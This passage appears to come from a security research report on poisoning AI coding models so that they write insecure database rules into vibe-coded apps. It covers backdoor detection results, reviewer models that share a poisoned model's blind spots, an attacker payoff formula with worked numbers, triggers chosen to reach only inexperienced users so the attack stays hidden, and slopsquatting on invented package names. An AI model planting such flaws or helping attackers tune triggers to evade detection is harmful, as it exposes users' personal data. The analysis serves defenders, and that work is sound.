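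The full test covered 117 models. Of these, 111 had about 7 billion parameters, and 27 of those were clean. The other six were larger poisoned models, with up to 34 billion parameters. The test used four published attacks and three weaknesses, including cross-site scripting. CodeScan classified more than 97% of the models correctly. Its average F1 score, which penalises both missed attacks and false alarms, was about 0.98 out of 1.

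These results are strong for attacks like the ones tested. The researchers poisoned the models by fine-tuning them on data in which 1% to 5% of the examples were planted, and all the code was in Python. A weaker tendency learned from a few hundred poisoned documents in pretraining might not produce such a consistent pattern.

The method also requires the defender to name the weakness in advance, and the clean prompts must normally lead to secure code. Both requirements are hard to meet for database rules. The condition `true` is fine for a menu but not for a clinic's data, so the analysing model would need information about the table's purpose. Unpoisoned models also write overly open rules fairly often, and CodeScan could mistake these for an attack. An app builder would still want to know about such rules, since the resulting sites would be just as exposed.

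Only the platform or the model's developer could realistically run such a scan. The physiotherapist can't control how the model's answer begins, because she sends her request through a chat window and the app builder adds its own text.

### When the checker learned from the same data

A reviewer helps most when its mistakes differ from those of the agent that wrote the code. Suppose an agent leaves a serious flaw in 20 of 100 sites and a reviewing model misses 30% of flaws. If the model's misses are unrelated to the causes of the agent's mistakes, about six flawed sites remain, but if it has exactly the same blind spots as the agent, all 20 do.

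A model reviewing its own code falls between these extremes. It can detect some of its mistakes, since Deng and colleagues found agents that identified a risk but delivered the flawed code anyway. Review by a different model should help more, because the models in Wu and colleagues' benchmark did not all fail on the same tasks.

Poisoning makes it more likely that the model reviewing the code will miss the same flaws as the model that wrote it. If a model learned from planted files that `true` is the usual rule for patient bookings, it may not flag that rule in a review. The trigger may also be present during the review, because the reviewer reads the same project. Switching to another company's model solves this only if that company didn't collect the same planted files, and AI companies use much of the same public code. The poisoning experiments tested the code that models write but not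 whether a poisoned model would flag its own planted code, so the size of this effect is unknown.

CodeScan also depends on a clean checker, because it uses GPT-5-mini to decide whether a pattern is insecure. But the defender can use a newer checker than the attacker planned for, since the attacker has to choose how to disguise the code when he plants the files, perhaps a year before anyone uses the poisoned model. Yan and colleagues found that GPT-5 could identify some of the code disguised in an earlier attack to fool GPT-4.

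Checks that don't rely on a model's opinion avoid the problem. Semgrep searches code for written patterns, and a script can test whether the bookings are exposed by requesting them without logging in. An app builder could run such a script on every site that stores personal data, and ask the maker only who is supposed to see the data.

### Who is responsible

All four companies leave the security of the application to the customer. Lovable tells makers that they are "still responsible" for it and should consider a professional review if the data is sensitive. Base44's *Security overview* makes makers responsible for their security settings, and Supabase says application security remains each customer's responsibility. Replit warns that AI-generated code still needs a security review.

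The same companies reassure people who can't do this. Base44 tells makers they don't need to be security experts to build a safe application. Lovable told solo builders in its June announcement that they didn't need to know what row-level security policies are, but in its documentation it advises them to review those policies often.

Official UK guidance is aimed mainly at organisations and the security industry. In a speech on 24 March 2026, Richard Horne, head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), called for safeguards so that AI coding tools would become "a net positive for security" (Infosecurity Magazine's *RSA Conference*). He also saw an opportunity, because he said hand-written software is "consistently vulnerable" (ITPro's *NCSC warns vibe coding poses a major risk to businesses*). An NCSC blog post published alongside the speech described vibe coding as currently an "intolerable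 risk" for many organisations (Computer Weekly's *Cyber pros must grasp the vibe coding nettle, says NCSC chief*).

The NCSC has also cautioned against relying on AI to find vulnerabilities. Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities* reports the agency's advice that organisations still need human expertise and a process for fixing what the AI finds, both of which a small clinic usually lacks.

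The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, requires manufacturers of software and other "products with digital elements" to supply these products with secure default settings and no known exploitable vulnerabilities. Manufacturers must also deal with new vulnerabilities during a support period. As adopted, the Act's duty to report actively exploited vulnerabilities applies from 11 September 2026, and most of its other duties apply from 11 December 2027.

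The Act covers only products supplied in the course of a commercial activity, so it does not apply to a hobbyist who shares an application without trying to profit from it. A free application can still be covered, because the Act's recitals also treat some ways of making money from users' personal data as commercial.

The physiotherapist runs a business, but she sells treatment, not software. The Act's recitals exclude websites that don't support the functions of a product, so her booking site is probably outside the Act too. That could change if she turned it into a phone app. Lovable's publishing guide explains how to do this by wrapping the site in a small program for the app stores. A manufacturer can be someone who has software developed and markets it under their own name, so she could be responsible for code that an agent wrote. Small firms get some relief, such as simpler paperwork,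 but no general exemption.

An app builder that runs purely as a cloud service is largely outside the Act as well. Lovable has a mobile app for building projects, and the Act probably covers that app and the remote processing it depends on. Lovable would then have duties for the security of its own product, but it wouldn't become the manufacturer of the clinic's site.

The General Data Protection Regulation matters more for a clinic in the EU. It requires the clinic to protect patients' data with measures appropriate to the risk, whoever wrote the software, and places security duties on companies that process the data for the clinic. The clinic must normally report a breach to the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. If a stranger copies a database table that was left open, the physiotherapist may never find out, so the 72 hours may never start.

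## How the absence of review changes an attacker's payoff

An attacker who could poison a coding model would still have to decide whether it was worth the trouble. In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) use a simple model of such decisions for attackers who want money. The attacker's payoff is the profit from each successful attack multiplied by the number of people affected, minus the cost of finding the flaw and working out how to use it.

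Nobody appears to have published a similar calculation for poisoned coding models. The formula below extends the earlier calculation to that case. It is original to this report, not an established model, and its inputs are illustrative unless the text cites a source.

**Added gain = N × h × p × (1 − r) × (1 − s) × u × v × (1 − b) − C**

The gain is "added" because it leaves out whatever the attacker could have taken from the same applications without poisoning anything.

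| Term | Meaning | What researchers have measured |
|---|---|---|
| N | Applications that people publish using the poisoned model before the attack ends | Lovable reports 1.2 million new projects a week, but not which model writes them |
| h | Share of those that contain the trigger | Nothing |
| p | Chance that the model writes the insecure code when the trigger is present | Between 1% and 95%, in laboratory tests on Python code |
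| r | Chance that a person removes the flaw | Professionals working alone didn't accept 18% of planted flaws in one small experiment |
| s | Chance that an automatic check removes it, if no person has | Nothing independent for app builders' current checks |
| u | Chance that the attacker finds the application and can use the flaw | Nothing for planted flaws |
| v | Average profit from one usable flaw | Nothing for applications of this kind |
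| b | Share of those applications already open to the same attacker through an accidental flaw | 64% had broken access control in an audit, while scans found 10% to 20% with data open to strangers |
| C | Cost of planting the behaviour | Nothing for a commercial model |

Suppose people use a poisoned model to build and publish a million applications, and 1% of them are booking sites for clinics, which contain the trigger. The model writes the planted flaw into half of these, or 5,000 sites. Nobody reads the code, but an automatic check removes half of the flaws, which leaves 2,500. The attacker finds and can exploit 40% of those, or 1,000 sites, and makes $20 from each, for a total of $20,000. If he could have broken into 64% of the 1,000 sites anyway, poisoning added only $7,200. If the poisoning cost him $5,000, his net gain from it is $2,200.

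Because the terms are multiplied together, one small term can make the attack unprofitable. If the attacker could find and use only 4% of the sites, he would add $720 and lose money. The profit per flaw also has to be an average. *Where Do All the Attacks Go? (2011)* gives the example that a dog's name may occasionally open a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than they are worth. Similarly, a hospital's records might sell for a lot, but most of the attacker's 1,000 sites won't belong to hospitals.

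### How much a reviewer takes away

The table shows how the attacker's gain changes if everything in the example stays the same except who reads the code.

| Who reads the code | Planted flaws removed | Gain before the cost of planting | Gain after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% | $7,200 | $2,200 |
| A professional working alone | 20% | $5,760 | $760 |
| A strict review team | 90% | $720 | −$4,280 |

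If a professional reviewer catches 20% of planted flaws, the attacker earns only 1.25 times as much from unreviewed code as from reviewed code, before subtracting the cost of planting. If a strict team catches 90%, he earns ten times as much from unreviewed code as from code that the team has passed. The 20% is close to what Oh and colleagues observed in their laboratory, and the 90% is a guess about an unusually good team.

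Subtracting the $5,000 cost of planting widens the relative differences. Going from a professional's quick look to no review nearly triples the attacker's profit, from $760 to $2,200, because the quick look had removed most of a thin margin. If planting cost $50 instead, the ratio between those profits would return to about 1.25. If it cost $50,000, the attack would lose money even with no review.

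Vibe coding by non-programmers can also attract attackers mainly because it produces more applications, rather than because those applications go unreviewed. Suppose professionals publish 200,000 applications and remove 20% of planted flaws, leaving up to 160,000 applications with one. Non-programmers then publish another 800,000 without any review, which raises the total to 960,000, six times as many. If the non-programmers had reviewed their code as well as the professionals do, the total would still have risen fivefold, to 800,000.

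### Competition from accidental flaws

If the physiotherapist's agent has already left her bookings open by mistake, a planted flaw in the same table gives the attacker nothing extra. Deng and colleagues found broken access control in 64% of applications. If all of those were open to the same attacker, poisoning would add only 36% of what it would if none were.

The true share could be quite different. Some access-control flaws only work for someone with an account, or expose less than a planted flaw would. If only 20% of applications were already open, as the scans suggest for an attacker without an account, poisoning would keep 80% of its value. But accidental flaws are probably more common than average in the applications where a planted flaw would survive, because nobody checks those applications for either kind.

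A criminal whose current method works also has little reason to pay for a new one. *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021) studies attackers who target large numbers of ordinary computers. Developing an exploit (a working way to use a flaw) costs these attackers a lot, while running an old one costs very little. The model therefore predicts that they will keep using an exploit until so many machines have been fixed that it is no longer profitable.

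They tested this on two million attack signatures recorded by the security company Symantec. Attackers generally used one exploit at scale for each version of a program and left its other flaws alone. When the researchers compared attacks 1,000 days apart, about 20% still used the same exploits.

The one exception supports the explanation. Attackers used a second exploit against the same version of Internet Explorer, but its code was essentially a rearranged copy of the first, so it took almost no effort to develop. AI systems that make exploits easier to write should make attackers quicker to try new methods in general. But they don't remove the main difficulty of poisoning, which is getting files into another company's training data and having the behaviour last until release.

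These records predate coding agents and come from ordinary computers. Allodi and colleagues also acknowledge that a shortage of skilled exploit writers could produce a similar pattern. But the point applies fairly directly to vibe-coded sites. A criminal could have used a script to collect the email addresses that the Handelsblatt analysis found exposed, without waiting a year for a poisoned model.

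### How some users protect the rest

The formula treats each application separately, but thousands of people use the same model. One person who spots a planted flaw and reports it could end the attack for everyone.

Suppose the poisoned model writes its flaw 5,000 times, as in the example, and each time there is a 0.1% chance that somebody notices and reports it. The chance that nobody ever does is 0.999^5000, or about 0.7%. On average, the first report would come after about 1,000 flaws. If that report ended the attack, the attacker would get only about a fifth of the applications he had counted on. If the code went only to people who couldn't recognise the flaw, there would be no reports and he would get all 5,000.

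On these numbers, the absence of review multiplies the attacker's payoff by about five because the attack stays secret, and by only 1.25 because individual flaws get through. Secrecy increases N, the number of applications that people publish before the attack ends, but does not affect r.

One report might not be enough to expose the attack, though. A web developer who finds `using (true)` in a table of patients will probably assume that the model made an ordinary mistake, correct the line and move on. To uncover the attack, somebody has to notice that the model makes this mistake for clinics and not for shops. If the model's developer investigated only after five reports, the attack would have a 44% chance of staying hidden through all 5,000 flaws. The 0.1% chance that a flaw is reported is also a guess. If professionals reviewed less carefully and that chance fell to 0.01%, the attack would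 stay hidden 61% of the time even if the model's developer investigated every report. Non-programmers therefore lose some protection when professionals stop reading their own code.

The protection also depends on competent users encountering the same trigger. If they saw only 1,000 of the 5,000 flaws, the attack would stay hidden 37% of the time, assuming one report was enough to expose it. To have a 90% chance of staying hidden, the attacker would have to limit the number of flaws competent users saw to about 100.

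A trigger could partly separate the two groups. Tran and colleagues describe inexperienced "vibe coders" as the people who benefit from letting an agent build whole features, while senior engineers prefer autocomplete and editing, which give them more control. The instructions sent to a poisoned model might be enough to distinguish these two kinds of work. The text that an app builder adds to each request could also identify that builder's customers.

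But a trigger that covered all of Lovable's customers would also reach many competent people. In the company's survey, about a fifth of its builders did not describe their roles as non-technical. Outside researchers also test Lovable's sites frequently, and its staff can examine code from many customers at once. *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* makes the related point that attacks on millions of people are hard to hide and alert both defenders and rival criminals. A narrow trigger would be easier to keep secret, but fewer applications would then contain the flaw.

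Discovering the planted rule wouldn't repair the applications people had already published. The model's developer could withdraw or retrain the model, which would protect new sites, and Lovable could scan its customers' databases for the rule. Someone would still have to correct each affected database. A physiotherapist who had moved her site to another host might never hear about the problem.

### What else could make poisoning more attractive

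Vibe-coded applications are easy to find and built similarly. Deng and colleagues found Lovable projects on GitHub by searching for a tag that names Lovable as the page's author. The tag normally remains in the published page, so an attacker could search live sites for it. Most of the applications use the same few technologies, so he could also plant examples for a single combination of tools and test every site he found with one script. This makes u larger and C smaller in the formula.

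An attacker who expects no human reader can also use a cruder payload. In the TrojanPuzzle experiments, leaving out the most suspicious part of the planted line cut the success rate from about 42% to 20%, so an attacker who didn't need that disguise could double p. However, the disguise was meant to get past filters on the training data, which don't depend on who uses the finished model. Lovable's quick scan should also flag a crude payload such as `using (true)`. The attacker therefore benefits most from the lack of a reader when automatic checks would miss a flaw but an engineer would spot it, as with the pair of rules that lets Ana make herself a member of staff.

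Flaws may also last longer when nobody can find them. In the model by Allodi and colleagues, the number of vulnerable systems shrinks at a constant rate as owners install repairs. An attacker who arrives after six months finds 1.6% of the flaws still open if owners fix half of the remaining ones every month, and 71% if they fix half every year. That is a factor of about 45, much larger than the factor of 1.25 from a professional's quick look.

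Nobody has measured how long flaws last in vibe-coded applications, but other small software provides some evidence. Carlini and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet examine 200 Chrome extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users. It flagged 54 as potentially vulnerable, and the researchers confirmed flaws in 19. They wrote to the developers, but only one replied and repaired the extension. Those developers had presumably written their code, or at least understood it.

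In the projects that Deng and colleagues collected, 68% had no more than 30 days between the first and last recorded change. This suggests that many makers build an application over a short period and then leave it alone, although some of the projects may still have been in progress when the researchers collected them. The physiotherapist might use her booking site for years without asking an agent to change it again.

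### Whether small applications are worth attacking

The worked example's figure of $20 a site could easily be too high, since a small clinic's bookings may not be worth much. *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* argues that getting into a system is often much easier than making money from it. For example, banks can reverse fraudulent transfers, and most stolen passwords for other accounts have no buyers. Criminals reportedly paid $100 to $180 for a thousand infected machines in developed countries, or 10 to 18 cents each. At 18 cents, the 1,000 usable flaws in the worked example would bring in $180 instead of $20,000, though medical details may sell for more than a hijacked computer.

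Finding the few profitable victims also takes a lot of effort. In the article's example, one target in 10,000 is profitable and the attacker needs one attempt in 20 to succeed. To reach that rate, he would need a visible feature 500 times as common among profitable targets as among the rest. A trigger could do part of this sorting in advance. If the model wrote the flaw only for applications that take payments or hold patient records, the attacker wouldn't waste effort on recipe sites. He would still have to find those applications.

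AI is making small targets cheaper to attack. *Ransomware 3.0 (2025)* describes a prototype in which a language model carries out an extortion attack from start to finish. Each run cost about $0.70 at GPT-5 prices, so criminals could profit from victims they once ignored. Carlini and colleagues spent $270 on the Chrome extensions and found three high-severity flaws, or $90 per flaw. They considered this too expensive for most criminals in 2025 but expected prices to fall, and models have since become much better at finding flaws.

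That trend raises v, the profit from each usable flaw, but it also raises b, the share of sites already open to the attacker. An AI system that makes it worthwhile to extort a small clinic can also find accidental flaws in the clinic's site. If cheap AI attacks raised b from 64% to 80%, the share of sites left for poisoning to open would fall from 36% to 20%. The profit per flaw would then have to rise to 1.8 times its previous level to keep the gain from poisoning the same.

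These calculations apply to criminals who want money. A government's spies might care about a single ministry or journalist and be willing to lose money on everything else. Secrecy and control over where the flaw appears would matter more to them than the average profit. They could also rely less on accidental flaws, because the one application they wanted might not have any.

### Package names that models invent

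Criminals can also exploit coding models without poisoning them, because a model sometimes recommends a package that doesn't exist. An attacker can register the made-up name with a public registry, such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python, and upload malicious code under it. The next time a model recommends that name, the coding agent may install and run the attacker's package. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

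In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen and colleagues found that, on average, at least 5.2% of the packages recommended by commercial models didn't exist, compared with 21.7% for open-source models. They collected 205,474 different invented names.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same programming requests to five newer models in April 2026. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned didn't exist, so the open model was no longer much worse than the others. Of the invented names, 104 were common to all five models, and an attacker who registered one of those could reach customers of several AI companies. Churilov estimates that finding the names with a survey of this size would cost an attacker about $1,160, and registering a package is free.

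The risk is smaller for typical vibe-coded applications, because they use JavaScript or its close relative TypeScript. Only 0.6% to 1.1% of the JavaScript answers contained an invented package, compared with 3.9% to 5.9% of the Python answers. Outsiders could register 12 of the 16 JavaScript names that all five models invented. Those 12 came up 61 times in about 100,000 answers. An attacker could catch more of these mistakes by also registering names that only some of the models invent, but these are harder to predict. *WildCode Revisited (2025)*, which used requests from real conversations, found that newer models invented fewer packages and mostly invented names that came up only once, which are useless to an attacker.

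So far, attackers have made little use of invented package names. Within about six months, somebody had registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names that Churilov's models generated. At least one of those packages contained malware, but Churilov didn't inspect most of the others, and researchers sometimes register such names to keep criminals from using them. The models also generated at least 23 names that had previously hosted malware. If so few criminals use an attack that costs about $1,000 to prepare, few are likely to choose a slower and less certain one.

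However, invented package names can spread without any attacker. Eriksen's *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* describes react-codeshift, a JavaScript package that had never existed. By January 2026, 237 GitHub repositories contained instructions for agents to install it, because people had copied and translated the instructions without checking them. When Eriksen registered the name with an empty package, downloads began.

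Models also invent names for skills, the instruction files mentioned earlier. *Skills That Don't Exist (2026)* reports that an attacker who registered the 500 most common invented names would have covered 57% of the invented recommendations in one experiment. Skills may therefore be easier to attack this way than JavaScript packages, because the mistakes are concentrated on fewer names.

The lack of review also helps this attacker. An engineer might look up an unfamiliar package and notice that it was a week old and had no users, but the physiotherapist may not know that her agent installed anything. The lack of review therefore makes both attacks more profitable, so on its own it gives criminals little reason to prefer poisoning.

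| Route | Cost of getting started | Main difficulty for the attacker | What stops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using accidental flaws | A script and a list of sites | Rivals can take the same data | Somebody closes each flaw |
| Registering invented names | About $1,160 to find names, and registration is free | Predicting names that models will repeat | The registry blocks the name or removes the package |
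| Poisoning a model | Unknown for a commercial model | Getting the behaviour into the model and making it last | The developer retrains the model, but published sites keep the flaw |

Registries can protect all their users at once by blocking a package name. PyPI's naming rules blocked most of the Python names on an earlier version of Churilov's list, leaving 41 that an outsider could register. *Beware of Agentic Botnets (2026)* recommends that platforms predict which names models are likely to invent and register them before attackers do. No comparable organisation can block a planted database rule, because many sites use the same code legitimately.

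### What happens as accidental flaws become rarer

App-building platforms are trying to remove accidental flaws, and each flaw they remove makes poisoning more valuable in comparison. Suppose accidental flaws leave 64 of 100 clinic sites open to an attacker. Planting a flaw in all 100 would give him access to 36 more. If the platforms fixed three-quarters of the accidental flaws, leaving 16 sites open, the planted flaw would give him access to 84 more.

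Whether poisoning becomes that much more valuable depends on how platforms reduce accidental flaws. Better instructions to the model can prevent accidental flaws but may do little against a planted one, since they made almost no difference to Tran and colleagues' poisoned model. An app builder that relied only on better instructions could lower b without raising s, which would leave the attacker with all 84 sites.

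A check on the finished site can remove both planted and accidental flaws. If it caught three-quarters of the planted flaws too, poisoning would add 21 sites instead of 84. That is fewer than the original 36, but more than the 16 accidental openings. Originally, poisoning added only about half as many sites as accidental flaws did. In this example, the check makes poisoning less profitable than it was originally only if it removes more than 57% of the planted flaws.

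A criminal who makes money from open databases would then have a reason to look for a new method, as Allodi and colleagues' model predicts. Fixing accidental flaws is still worthwhile, because even if the attacker turned to poisoning, 37 of the 100 sites would be open after the check, compared with 64 before it with no poisoning.
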